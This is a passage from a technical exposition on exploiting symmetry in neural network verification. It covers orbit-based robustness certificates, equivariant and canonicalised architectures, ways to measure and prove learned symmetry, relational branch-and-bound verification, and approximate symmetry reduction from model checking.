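The whole group maps the set of all lists of n numbers, or of all molecules with N atoms, to itself. But local robustness concerns only a small box around one image x. A quarter-turn maps this box to the box around the rotated image, and the two boxes coincide only if the rotation leaves x unchanged. The quotient theorem can therefore use only the stabiliser of x, the group elements that leave x unchanged. For a photograph of a cat, the stabiliser contains only the identity, so D has to be the whole box.

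The verifier could skip the duplicated part even if the boxes around an image and its rotated copy only partly overlap. They overlap only if the two images differ by at most 2δ at every pixel, where δ is the permitted change per pixel. When δ is small, an ordinary photograph and its rotated copy differ by more than 2δ at some pixels, so their boxes don't overlap.

Some scientific data has larger stabilisers. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes k points spaced evenly around a circle with another point at the centre. In three dimensions, 4k rotations and reflections leave this arrangement unchanged once the points are renumbered to match. For k = 6, a robustness query could use a group of 24 elements. The perturbed inputs would have to form a Euclidean ball, though, because a sixth of a turn does not map a coordinate box to itself.

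Stabilisers also constrain the outputs. If g·x = x, then ρ(g)f(x) = f(g·x) = f(x), so the output has at least the symmetry of the input. Lin and colleagues call this Curie's principle. For example, suppose a steering network is equivariant under mirror reflection, which reverses the sign of the steering angle. If the scene is perfectly symmetric, with an obstacle straight ahead, the network must output zero. A specification that requires it to steer at least ten degrees to either side fails at that input, so the verifier has a counterexample without searching for one.

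### Reusing a proof across an orbit

If an invariant network is robust in the box around an image x, it is equally robust in the box around every g·x. One proof therefore covers all four quarter-turn orientations of a photograph. Proving robustness for the original photograph still takes as much computation as before, so the reuse helps only if someone needs guarantees for the rotated versions too.

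Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) turned this reuse into an explicit method in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. They start with a region B in which a classifier provably gives every point the same label y. If the classifier is invariant under a group, it also gives the label y to every point in the orbits of B's points, because each is a transformed copy of a point in B. They call the guarantee for this larger region an orbit-based certificate. The argument works for any method of proving robustness on B.

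They obtain B by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. If the network assigns this label with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They estimate p from 10,000 samples, and each guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Smoothing with this noise preserves invariance under rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings of points.

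Their inputs are point clouds, lists of points in two or three dimensions. Checking whether the enlarged region contains a new cloud takes little computation. For translations, the user subtracts the average displacement of the points and measures the length of what remains. For rotations, the user applies a standard matrix formula to find the rotation that best aligns the new cloud with the original, then measures the remaining distance.

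Schuchardt and Günnemann tested the rotation certificate on computer-aided design models of objects from 40 categories and on handwritten digits converted to point clouds. They perturbed each cloud by a random displacement of length 0.1 and then rotated it by up to ten degrees. The share of samples that were correctly classified and provably robust fell almost to zero at two degrees with the ordinary smoothing certificate, but stayed nearly constant up to ten degrees with the orbit-based one. The size of the gap is unsurprising because the ordinary certificate doesn't use the invariance and has to count the rotation as part of the perturbation.

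They also derived the strongest certificates possible from p and the invariance alone. For translations, the orbit-based certificate is already the strongest. For rotations, a stronger one exists, and it helps when the noise is large relative to the point cloud. At noise levels that kept the classifiers accurate, it added almost nothing, and in the rotation test it guaranteed no sample that the orbit-based certificate missed.

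Robustness needs a different definition when the output should transform with the input. For example, a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms should rotate its predictions when the molecule rotates, so a constant output would be wrong. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) defines robustness for such tasks by undoing the transformation before comparing outputs. A prediction f(x) is robust if, for every x′ within distance δ of x and every g in G, the distance between f(x) and ρ(g⁻¹)f(g·x′) is at most τ, the largest acceptable change in the output.

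For an exactly equivariant network, ρ(g⁻¹)f(g·x′) equals f(x′), so the new definition is equivalent to ordinary robustness. Any existing robustness verifier for an equivariant network therefore proves the new property without modification, even though the property looks stronger.

The result is useful because the stronger statement can be hard to check directly. That statement covers every input that some transformation brings within distance δ of x, and finding that transformation resembles the orbit problem in model checking. For graphs, the distance is the number of edges that must be added or removed to make two graphs the same apart from how their nodes are numbered, and computing it is NP-hard. A proof that an equivariant graph network tolerates three changed edges in one numbering covers every graph within a distance of three, without anyone having to compute that distance.

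Schuchardt and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict molecular forces, again using randomised smoothing. For displacements of up to two femtometres, the average guaranteed limit on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test error. A chemical bond is roughly one ångström (100,000 femtometres) long, so the guarantee covers only tiny displacements, such as the errors left by previous steps of a simulation.

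Other statistical guarantees carry over along orbits. In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), a network predicts how its surroundings will change, and test data from one fundamental region sets a limit on how far ahead to trust its predictions. Because the network is exactly equivariant, the same limit applies to all transformed situations without new data. *Certified World Models* (2026) traces such results to the classical fact that the expected error of an equivariant estimator is constant on orbits.

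*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) proves that the margin by which an equivariant classifier scores its chosen label above the others, and the size of that margin's gradient, are constant on each orbit. It concludes that equivariant networks have tighter robustness bounds. The theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a network may be equally fragile at every point of an orbit.

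### Three ways to build in exact symmetry

All of these results assume an exactly symmetric network. Designers can build one by making every layer equivariant or by symmetrising an ordinary network as a whole, a distinction that *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) takes from earlier work. They can symmetrise a network by averaging over the group or by canonicalising the input.

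Composing equivariant layers gives an equivariant network. If f₁ and f₂ are equivariant, then f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)). The symmetry forces some weights to be equal. For example, a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs is equivariant under the swap if it computes ax₁ + bx₂ and bx₁ + ax₂, which needs two different weights instead of four. The result is still an ordinary network, so a verifier can use it unchanged and it has no extra ReLUs. The symmetry holds over the real numbers, but in rounded arithmetic, adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits.

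*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, states that a single non-equivariant layer breaks the symmetry of the whole network. ReLUs preserve the symmetry if the group only permutes coordinates, as quarter-turns permute the pixels of a square image, but not if it rotates vectors in general. For example, applying a quarter-turn to (1, 1) and then ReLU to each coordinate gives (0, 1), while applying ReLU first gives (−1, 1). Networks with rotational symmetry often multiply each vector by a number computed from invariant quantities such as its length. These products are not piecewise linear, so methods designed for ReLU networks do not apply to them directly.

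Convolutional networks are not exactly equivariant under every shift of the image, because a shift moves some pixels past the edge. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves exact equivariance for a restricted set of whole-pixel shifts, on a part of the input that excludes a safety margin at the edges. A proof that relies on shift symmetry has to stay within these limits.

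Group averaging works for any network f and finite group G. The averaged network computes

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g⁻¹)f(g·x),

where the sum runs over all g in G. If x is replaced by h·x, the same terms appear in a different order, each transformed by ρ(h), so f̄ is exactly equivariant. Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, use a related construction that keeps the outputs for all the transformed inputs in a list instead of averaging them. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn then shifts the list by one place. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, a network built in this way identified both the digit and its rotation in 96.8 per cent of cases.

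Bao and Song point out that the construction adds no parameters, since all the copies share their weights. For a verifier, the number of ReLUs matters more, and it grows by a factor of |G|. Averaging a network with 300 ReLUs over four rotations gives a network with 1,200, which raises the upper limit on the number of phase combinations from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹²⁰⁰. Checking only D reduces the input set by a factor of about four, so the construction seems a poor way to save verification work.

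Sometimes the copies need not be verified together. Suppose that Y is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, and that G maps X and Y to themselves. If the original network f meets the specification on all of X, every term in the sum lies in Y, and so does their average. Verifying f is therefore enough to verify f̄, but symmetry does not reduce the work of verifying f. The converse fails because averaging can cancel out errors that f makes on individual inputs.

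With canonicalisation, an ordinary network f receives the representative c(x) of the input's orbit, so the system computes f(c(x)) and is exactly invariant whatever f is. Let D be the set of representatives of the inputs in X. The system meets the specification on X exactly when f meets it on D, so the verifier handles only one copy of f and does not have to analyse the canonicalising step. Someone must still make sure that the code for this step is correct, which for a list of numbers means checking a sorting routine.

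Verifying a symmetric input set takes the least computation with canonicalisation, because the network stays the same size and can have any architecture. If the output should be equivariant, the system also has to transform f's output back. When the input has a non-trivial stabiliser, several transformations map it to the same representative, so it is ambiguous which one to undo.

### When canonicalisation is discontinuous

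Canonicalisation can make the output jump when the input changes slightly. Suppose the input is two points in the plane and c lists them in order of their first coordinate. For the points (0, 0) and (t, 1), the list starts with (0, 0) if t is slightly positive and with (t, 1) if t is slightly negative. The network f therefore receives very different lists in the two cases and may give them different labels.

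No other ordering rule avoids this problem. If two points at opposite ends of a circle's diameter rotate half a turn around the circle, a continuous rule keeps the same point first throughout. The points have then exchanged places, so the set is the same as at the start but the other position comes first. This contradicts the requirement that each set have only one representative.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no continuous canonicalisation exists for reorderings of two or more points in two or more dimensions, or for rotations of point clouds with at least as many points as dimensions. They also considered averaging over a subset of the group that depends on the input. If the group is finite and the inputs with no symmetry of their own form a single connected region, this keeps every continuous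 network continuous only when the subset is always the whole group. This result rules out a continuous canonicalisation for the quarter-turns of ordinary images.

Sorting a list of single numbers is an exception. Lists with two equal entries separate the space into regions, one for each ordering, so the inputs without symmetry do not form a connected set. Sorting is continuous and never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. A robustness proof for f in the box around the sorted list therefore also covers the box of the same size around the original list.

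Discontinuity doesn't matter for a specification on a symmetric input set, such as "no input in X gives an output above 1", because the quotient theorem does not require continuity. But it complicates checking local robustness, because a small box around one input can become several pieces in D that are far apart, and the verifier has to check f on each. In the example with two points, if t is 0.001 and the permitted change is 0.01, the verifier has to check both orderings. With many points whose first coordinates nearly coincide, the number of orderings may be enormous. If f gives different labels on different pieces, the failure is real, since an attacker could use the jump to change the output of the whole system. The same difficulty arises when checking limits on how fast the output may change, which matter for controllers.

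Discontinuity may also reduce accuracy. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) proves that it worsens the performance guarantees for canonicalised networks on new data. Dym and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits converted to 100 points in random order. It classified 25.5 per cent correctly without symmetrisation and 85.6 per cent when they sorted the points by horizontal position. Averaging over 25 random orderings gave 22.6 per cent, because 25 is a negligible fraction of the 100! possible orderings.

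Dym and colleagues take a weighted average over a few orderings, in which an ordering's weight falls to zero as it becomes ambiguous. This keeps the output continuous and reached up to 88.7 per cent on the digits. For n distinct points in d dimensions, n(d − 1) orderings are enough, which is 100 for their digits. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which the combination of canonicaliser and network is continuous, even if the canonicaliser alone is not. *LexiCan* (2026) focuses on exactness and computes a unique representative for every point cloud, including those with symmetries of their own. For a verifier, weighted averaging brings back much of the work that canonicalisation avoids. The verifier has to analyse many copies of the network at once, and multiplying their outputs by weights that depend on the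 input makes the system no longer piecewise linear.

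## How to find and prove a symmetry in a trained network

The quotient theorem applies only to a network known to be symmetric. Model-checking tools can establish symmetry from the program text, for instance with a compiler that checks the rules for scalarsets. Designers of an equivariant architecture know it is symmetric because they built it that way. An ordinary trained network has no such guarantee, and any symmetry it has came from the training data. Engineers can test for symmetry on transformed inputs, look for it in the weights, or try to prove it like any other specification.

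### Testing on transformed inputs

The simplest test applies a transformation g to an input x and measures the distance between the network's output f(g·x) and ρ(g)f(x), the output that exact equivariance would give. The equivariance error ε is the largest such distance over a stated input set, so testing samples gives only a lower bound on ε. Many papers report an average instead. *REViT-v2* (2026), which describes an image transformer with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry, uses the mean absolute difference between the two outputs. It measures this before training, on random weights, so any symmetry found comes from the design.

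For continuous transformations such as rotation, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the symmetry starts to fail. Let g_t be the rotation by a small angle t. They rotate the input by t, undo the rotation on the output, and differentiate at t = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t·x)] at t = 0.

The Lie derivative of f, written Lf, is zero everywhere if f is equivariant. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs.

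The Lie derivative follows a chain rule, so we can trace the error to individual layers. If a network first computes h and then f, its Lie derivative is (Lf)(h(x)) + J·(Lh)(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). Each layer contributes its own error, which later layers magnify or damp. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) uses the same decomposition to test whether a network behaves consistently when the sampling frequency of its input changes.

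Gruver and colleagues computed Lie derivatives for 410 trained image classifiers under shifts, rotations and shears. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors. Convolutional networks are designed for shift symmetry, yet at equal accuracy they were no more equivariant than transformers. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than the blurring filter that engineers add to convolutional networks to reduce it. A transformer fine-tuned on rotated handwritten digits misclassified 1.14 per cent of them, while six networks with built-in rotation symmetry misclassified between 0.68 and 2.28 per cent.

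The layer-by-layer analysis traced much of the error to aliasing. Operations such as ReLU, or dropping every second pixel, can create detail too fine for the pixel grid. This detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, which moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. Tests that shift images only by whole pixels miss this effect.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found that LEE can report an error for a network that is exactly equivariant. LEE requires the user to say how the features inside the network should transform, and users usually assume that the features rotate like an image. In some exactly equivariant networks, a rotation also mixes the channels, so this assumption is wrong. Schlesinger and colleagues instead measure whether the features of x and the features of g·x determine each other, without specifying how.

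They first tried this on a filter that detects horizontal changes in brightness, using all 65,536 binary images of 4 by 4 pixels. A half-turn reverses the sign of the filter's output, so the two outputs determine each other and the score is 1, the maximum. The score for a quarter-turn is 0.195. This calculation is impractical for large networks, so for those they compare the pattern of similarities among examples before and after the transformation. Training on transformed copies of the data (augmentation) usually raised this score.

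A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, provided that the features transform by a rotation, reflection or permutation. A score of 1 is weak evidence of a useful symmetry, because any network that never gives two inputs the same output scores 1 on the first test, with or without such a symmetry. Such a network's output determines the input, and hence the output for the transformed input. The quotient theorem needs a particular ρ(g) that maps the allowed outputs to themselves.

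A verifier has to deal with one particular network, and even ideal data augmentation does not make that network symmetric. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves, under mild conditions on the architecture and the initial weights, that the average over an ensemble of trained networks is equivariant, although most individual networks are not.

### Why an average is not a bound

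A function can have zero LEE on every test point without being invariant under rotation. For example, the Lie derivative of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂² under rotation is 2x₁x₂, which is zero on both axes. If all the test points lie on the axes, LEE is exactly zero, but a quarter-turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 2.

The test in this example went wrong because it used only some of the inputs and only infinitesimal rotations. Gruver and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the group, a Lie derivative of zero at every input and for every basic direction of the group implies full equivariance. In practice, they call the Lie derivative only a proxy for equivariance. It also cannot test symmetries such as swaps and mirror reflections, because these have no infinitesimal version.

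A network is likely to look much more equivariant on samples than can be proved over a verifier's whole input set. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in the training data. A verifier's input set is typically a box with thousands of dimensions, and hardly any of its points resemble the data.

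Measurement can still refute exact symmetry, because one sample that violates it is enough, and this saves the effort of trying to prove it. Measurement can also suggest which symmetry to prove. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) uses the inputs, outputs and gradients of a trained network to look for continuous symmetries that nobody specified in advance.

### Symmetry in the weights

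The closest thing to a program text is the weights themselves. Suppose a symmetry permutes the inputs by P₀ and the outputs by P_L. If there are permutations P₁, P₂ and so on of the neurons in each hidden layer such that

W_j P_{j−1} = P_j W_j

for every weight matrix W_j, and P_j leaves the layer's added constants unchanged, then every layer is equivariant and so is the whole network.

The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from the previous section has first-layer weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping the columns of this weight matrix gives the same result as swapping its rows, so swapping the inputs swaps the two neurons. The output adds the neurons with equal weights, so it does not change. Comparing a few weights therefore proves the symmetry for every input, without bounds or splits.

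*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses the fact that an invertible linear map can be applied before or after a ReLU layer with the same result only if it permutes the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. A search for symmetry in a ReLU network's weights can therefore concentrate on matching neurons.

The search can miss symmetries because an equivariant network need not have equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl give an example with two inputs, one hidden neuron that takes x₁ as its only input, and an output weight of zero. The output is always 0, so it is invariant under swapping the inputs. The hidden layer is not equivariant, because it treats the inputs differently and permuting a single neuron cannot compensate. Setting the hidden weights to zero gives an equivalent network with symmetric layers. Bökman and Kahl prove that such a rewriting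 always exists for swap-invariant networks without biases that have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. They also prove that an equivariant two-layer network with invertible weight matrices must have symmetric layers. For larger networks in general, nobody has shown whether a rewriting of the same size exists.

In another of their examples, every image in a dataset contains some shape together with its mirror image. A network with one filter that recognises the shape in one orientation gives the right answer for every image and its reflection. It is invariant on the data but not on images in general, and a symmetric filter of the same size would do worse. Textures such as an elephant's skin, which appear in many orientations in one photograph, may similarly lead networks to detect only one orientation.

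Bökman and Kahl conjecture that convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric data end up with nearly symmetric layers. To test this, they mirrored all the filters of a trained network, permuted the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the layers are symmetric, the averaged network should be as accurate as the original. They call the relative loss of accuracy the barrier. The table gives average results for VGG11, a standard 11-layer network, on small colour photographs. The invariance error is the distance between the outputs for an image and its reflection, relative to the size of the outputs.

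| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty for unequal outputs | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.19% |
| Symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.0000013 | 0.09% |

Ordinary augmentation left an error of 28 per cent, far too large to treat the network as symmetric. Adding the penalty sharply reduced both the error and the barrier, which supports the conjecture that a network trained to be invariant has nearly symmetric layers. The tiny error in the last row probably comes from rounding.

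Training could not make a larger network, ResNet50, exactly mirror-symmetric on images 224 pixels wide. Its layers repeatedly keep every second pixel, starting from the left edge, so they drop different pixels from an image than from its mirrored copy. With the penalty, the invariance error was 0.07. It fell to 0.002 when Bökman and Kahl widened the images by one pixel.

These layers are nearly symmetric, but the equation for the weights requires exact equality. Agreement between two filters to two decimal places does not prove that ε = 0.

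### Verifying two copies at once

If the weights do not show the symmetry, a verifier can treat it as a specification. Ordinary specifications concern a single run of the network, but a symmetry relates two, one on x and one on g·x. The usual solution is so to join two copies of the network into one that computes f(g·x) − ρ(g)f(x), and to prove that this difference stays within a tolerance. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* applies branch and bound to such differences, which yields a proof or a counterexample. In a small test, a convolutional network passed 85 per cent of its shift checks and failed at the padded edges of the image.

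Doubling the network doubles the number of ReLUs, to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, and squares the upper limit on the number of phase combinations.

Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, developed a method to avoid most of this growth. The property they verify is that, for every x between the limits B₁ and B₂,

|σ_out(f(x)) − f(σ_in(x))| ≤ M,

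where σ_in permutes the inputs, σ_out permutes the outputs and M is the tolerance. One of their examples is a network that receives the four hands in a game of bridge and predicts which team can make a game contract. Exchanging the hands of two partners should not change the answer.

The method tracks both copies together as a region of points c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where c is the centre and each coefficient αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the second copy receives them swapped. The joint input is then (x₁, x₂, x₂, x₁), the centre is (½, ½, ½, ½), and the vectors are (½, 0, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½, 0). The four numbers share two coefficients, so the region records exactly how the copies are related. Linear layers map it exactly to another region of the same kind.

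At a ReLU layer, the method groups neurons into tie classes. Two ReLUs are tied if their weighted sums have the same sign at every point of the region. This happens only if both sums are always positive, both are always negative, or one is a positive multiple of the other. For example, with the centre (0.5, 2, 1, 1) and the vectors (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0), the fourth sum is always twice the first, and the second is always twice the third. The four ReLUs therefore form two tie classes, which leaves at most four combinations of phases instead of 16.

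The method handles even these without splitting. It cuts each vector into one piece per tie class, gives every piece its own coefficient between −1 and 1, and applies ReLU to the centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that the new region contains every output the ReLU layer can produce. Because the method does not split, the region may also contain points that the layer cannot produce.

Tie classes work well when the layers themselves are symmetric. Every neuron in one copy then has a partner in the other copy with exactly the same weighted sum, so the partners are tied and share their coefficients. When the method subtracts the outputs, the shared terms cancel. In the worked example of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the difference is exactly 0, although the individual sums range from about −1,000 to 1,000.

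A second pass starts from the set of output pairs that satisfy the property and works backwards, computing at each layer a set of values guaranteed to lead to such outputs. An exact calculation through a ReLU layer could produce exponentially many pieces, so the method keeps only two: the part where all the sums are positive, and another chosen to cover as much as possible of what the forward pass can reach. It carries only the first part further back. If the forward region lies inside the backward set at any layer, the property holds. Otherwise, the method searches for inputs that lead close to the violation and runs the network on them. If none is a real counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

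### What the benchmarks show

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested networks that identify the largest of n inputs. The symmetry is that cyclically shifting the inputs should shift the outputs in the same way. For comparison, they gave the two-copy problem to Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, with a time limit of about 100 seconds.

The first networks tested had weights set by hand so that each layer was symmetric. With three inputs, the tie-class method proved the property in 0.07 seconds, while Marabou took 4.8 seconds and 2,046 splits. With four to ten inputs, the tie-class method took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and Marabou did not finish on any of them.

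The results were very different for networks trained by gradient descent. There were 40 questions, one for each of five tolerances at each of eight sizes.

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie classes | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Marabou on two copies | 2 | 28 | 10 |

The tie-class method was usually faster than Marabou at finding counterexamples in the larger networks. With eight inputs, it typically took about 1.6 seconds and Marabou about 43. But it proved symmetry only for the hand-made networks, where the equation for the weights would have proved it without analyzing regions. Gradient descent does not make two neurons exact multiples of each other, so few ReLUs with undecided phases would be tied.

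The refutations also show that testing a sample of inputs guarantees little. One network with four inputs met a tolerance of 0.9 on every test input, but both methods found a counterexample in under half a second. The outputs are meant to be 0 or 1, so an error of 0.9 is almost as large as the whole intended range.

### Splitting on the difference between two runs

Ordinary branch and bound is inefficient on a two-copy problem because it splits on whether one ReLU in one copy is active, while the property depends on the difference between the copies. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on that difference instead. Relational verification means proving properties that compare several runs.

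Their property is global robustness, which means that if two inputs in a region differ by at most δ in every coordinate, a chosen output differs by at most τ. This is closely related to symmetry, since checking either property involves pairing the two runs neuron by neuron and finding how far the values in each pair can differ.

The tool SABRE builds on an older method, RaVeN, which computes an interval for the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. In a linear layer the added constants cancel, so the output differences depend only on the weights and the input differences. At a ReLU, the output difference lies between 0 and the input difference. If the input difference can have either sign, the possible pairs of input and output differences form two triangles, which RaVeN has to cover with one larger shape. SABRE splits on the sign of the input difference, so each case is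 a single triangle that linear constraints describe tightly. In a tiny example, an ordinary split gave an interval from −0.15 to 0.15 for the final difference, while SABRE's split gave −0.067 to 0.15.

SABRE chooses the next split by using the dual of a linear program to estimate how much each candidate would tighten the final bound. The method is incomplete because individual ReLUs may remain undecided and the bounds may be too loose even after it has fixed the sign of every difference.

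Fukuda and colleagues ran 817 problems on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN solved 115 without splitting. The next table shows how many more problems each kind of splitting solved. The times are shares of the time limit, averaged over the problems that at least one splitting method solved.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Ordinary splits: added, time | SABRE: added, time |
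|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12, 88% | 67, 34% |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23, 79% | 54, 31% |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6, 89% | 27, 71% |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28, 72% | 23, 75% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24, 61% | 33, 51% |

SABRE was about 2.6 times as fast as ordinary splitting on the first two benchmarks, 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast on the convolutional digits and traffic signs, and slightly slower on the photographs. Runs that hit the time limit are counted as taking exactly that long, so the true ratios may be larger.

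On the photographs, SABRE added only five solutions, compared with 16 for ordinary splitting, when δ was smallest, but eight compared with four when δ was largest. Splitting on the difference between two runs gains little if the runs barely differ. Paired neurons in a nearly symmetric network also barely differ, so SABRE's advantage could shrink there too. Fukuda and colleagues did not test symmetry. Testing it would require SABRE to pair each neuron with its mirrored partner instead of with itself, using a matching like the one Bökman and Kahl compute.

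Even with SABRE, 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved, including more than half of those on ACAS Xu. The best single-run verifier in the 2026 competition solved every ACAS Xu problem it received. The comparison is rough because the specifications and tools differ, but two-run proofs seem considerably harder than one-run proofs.

### When proving the symmetry costs more than it saves

The symmetry proof is meant to let the verifier skip part of the input set. Suppose the group consists of a reflection g and the identity, and D is the half of X to be checked. To justify skipping the other half, the verifier must show that f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x) for every x in D. The first copy of the network then covers D and the second covers its reflection, so the proof requires analysing the network on all of X, including the half that was supposed to be skipped.

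Proving the symmetry also establishes more than the verification needs, because it fixes the exact value of f(g·x), while the original specification only requires f(g·x) to be an allowed output. A network can be safe by a wide margin on both halves of the input domain and still not be symmetric.

Model checkers avoid this circularity by reading the symmetry from the program text, which is much smaller than the state graph. When a network's symmetry is visible in its weights, proving it takes equally little computation. Checking W_j P_{j−1} = P_j W_j takes about one comparison per weight, or some 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. The neuron matching can come from an unreliable heuristic, since a wrong matching fails the check. The check also doesn't have to cover every element of the group. A swap of the first two objects and a cyclic shift of all n together generate all n! reorderings, so a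 network that is exactly equivariant under both is equivariant under all of them.

An expensive proof can also pay for itself if many queries use it. Let C be the cost of one query on the whole of X and S the cost of the symmetry proof. In the best case, symmetry divides the cost of each query by |G|. Then k queries cost kC without symmetry and S + kC/|G| with it, so the symmetry proof pays off when

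k > (S/C) · |G|/(|G| − 1).

If the symmetry proof takes ten times as much compute as a query, using a reflection saves compute overall only after 20 queries, and using a group of 24 elements only after about ten. No group can bring this threshold below S/C. The standard ACAS Xu benchmark has about four queries per network, so a two-copy proof would be worthwhile there only if it took little compute.

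Local robustness involves many more queries, because users may want guarantees for thousands of images and their reflections. But one symmetry proof can serve all these queries only if it covers a set that contains every box. Bounds over such a large set are loose, and loose bounds made verification about 17 times slower in the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues. Proving the symmetry separately on each box would keep the bounds tight, but each proof would then serve only one pair of boxes.

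Engineers can also change the network so that its weights have the symmetry. If Bökman and Kahl's matching pairs each channel with a partner that is matched back to it, averaging the weights with their mirrored and permuted copy makes the weight equation hold exactly. The constants that rescale each channel must be averaged in the same way, and the image width must suit the layers that drop pixels. The ResNet50 trained with the penalty and the wider images was 74.4 per cent accurate both before and after averaging. The same architecture trained without the penalty reached 76.4 per cent, so training for the symmetry lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

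## When the symmetry is only approximate

Most trained networks are at best nearly symmetric, so the quotient theorem does not apply to them directly. Model-checking researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with protocols whose rules are almost the same for every process. Their solutions give exact guarantees, but networks need a weaker one.

### Protocols that are almost symmetric

In *From Asymmetry to Full Symmetry*, Emerson and Trefler (1999) consider a reader and a writer that share a resource. Each process is neutral, trying or critical. When both are trying, only the writer can become critical. Swapping the two names is not an automorphism, because it turns that step of the writer into a step of the reader that the system lacks.

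Emerson and Trefler call a permutation a near automorphism if it maps states to states and, for every transition from s to t, either the system also has the permuted transition or s is fully symmetric, meaning that no permutation changes it. The swap qualifies because the only state with a missing transition is the one in which both processes are trying, and the swap leaves that state unchanged. The missing step would lead to "reader critical, writer trying", which is in the same orbit as "writer critical, reader trying", the state that the writer's step already reaches. The quotient is therefore the same with or without the missing step. It has five states instead of eight, and symmetric properties have the same truth value in the quotient and the original system.

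With more processes, few states are fully symmetric. If a reader and a writer are both trying and a third process is neutral, some permutations change the state, so near automorphisms no longer cover the priority rule. Rough symmetry does cover it, using a ranking of the processes that here puts writers above readers. It requires that if a process can take a step in one state, then in every state of the same orbit, the highest-ranked process in the same condition can take the matching step.

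In *Virtual Symmetry Reduction*, Emerson, Havlicek and Trefler call a system virtually symmetric if, for every missing transition from s to t that exact symmetry would require, the system already has a transition from s to some state in the orbit of t. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the map from states to orbits makes the system bisimilar to its quotient, so it is the weakest condition that guarantees this bisimilarity.

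Their example resembles a one-lane bridge with k cars on each side. At most k cars may be waiting or crossing, and only one may cross at a time. While cars from one side are waiting or crossing, cars from the other side may not join the queue. Once the queue and bridge are empty, either side may start. If all the cars were interchangeable, a western car could join a queue of eastern ones. The system doesn't allow this, but whenever the queue has room, at least one eastern car is still neutral and can join instead. The resulting state has the same number of neutral, waiting and crossing cars, so it lies in the same orbit. Rough symmetry fails here because the highest-ranked neutral car may be on the wrong side.

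*Virtual Symmetry Reduction* also shows how to detect such systems by counting missing transitions, and *Identification and Counter Abstraction for Full Virtual Symmetry* develops an efficient procedure for symbolic model checkers.

Sistla and Godefroid, in *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking*, record the asymmetry, so it need not be harmless. Suppose a controller grants a resource to one of three users, and user a has priority over b and c. When all three have requested it, the only transition is the grant to a. Their method adds the grants to b and c, which makes the users interchangeable, and builds a guarded annotated quotient of this larger system. Each transition in the quotient has a guard, a condition used to determine whether the original system has that transition. Here the guard is "if a has requested the resource, a gets it". The checker applies the guards as it explores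 the quotient, so its result is correct for the original system.

One test of the method used a model of FireWire, a standard for connecting devices, with three stations, one of which had priority. The guarded quotient had 24,361 states, while an ordinary quotient, which could swap only the two equal stations, had 71,921. Checking a safety property took 36 seconds with the guarded quotient and 95 seconds with the ordinary one.

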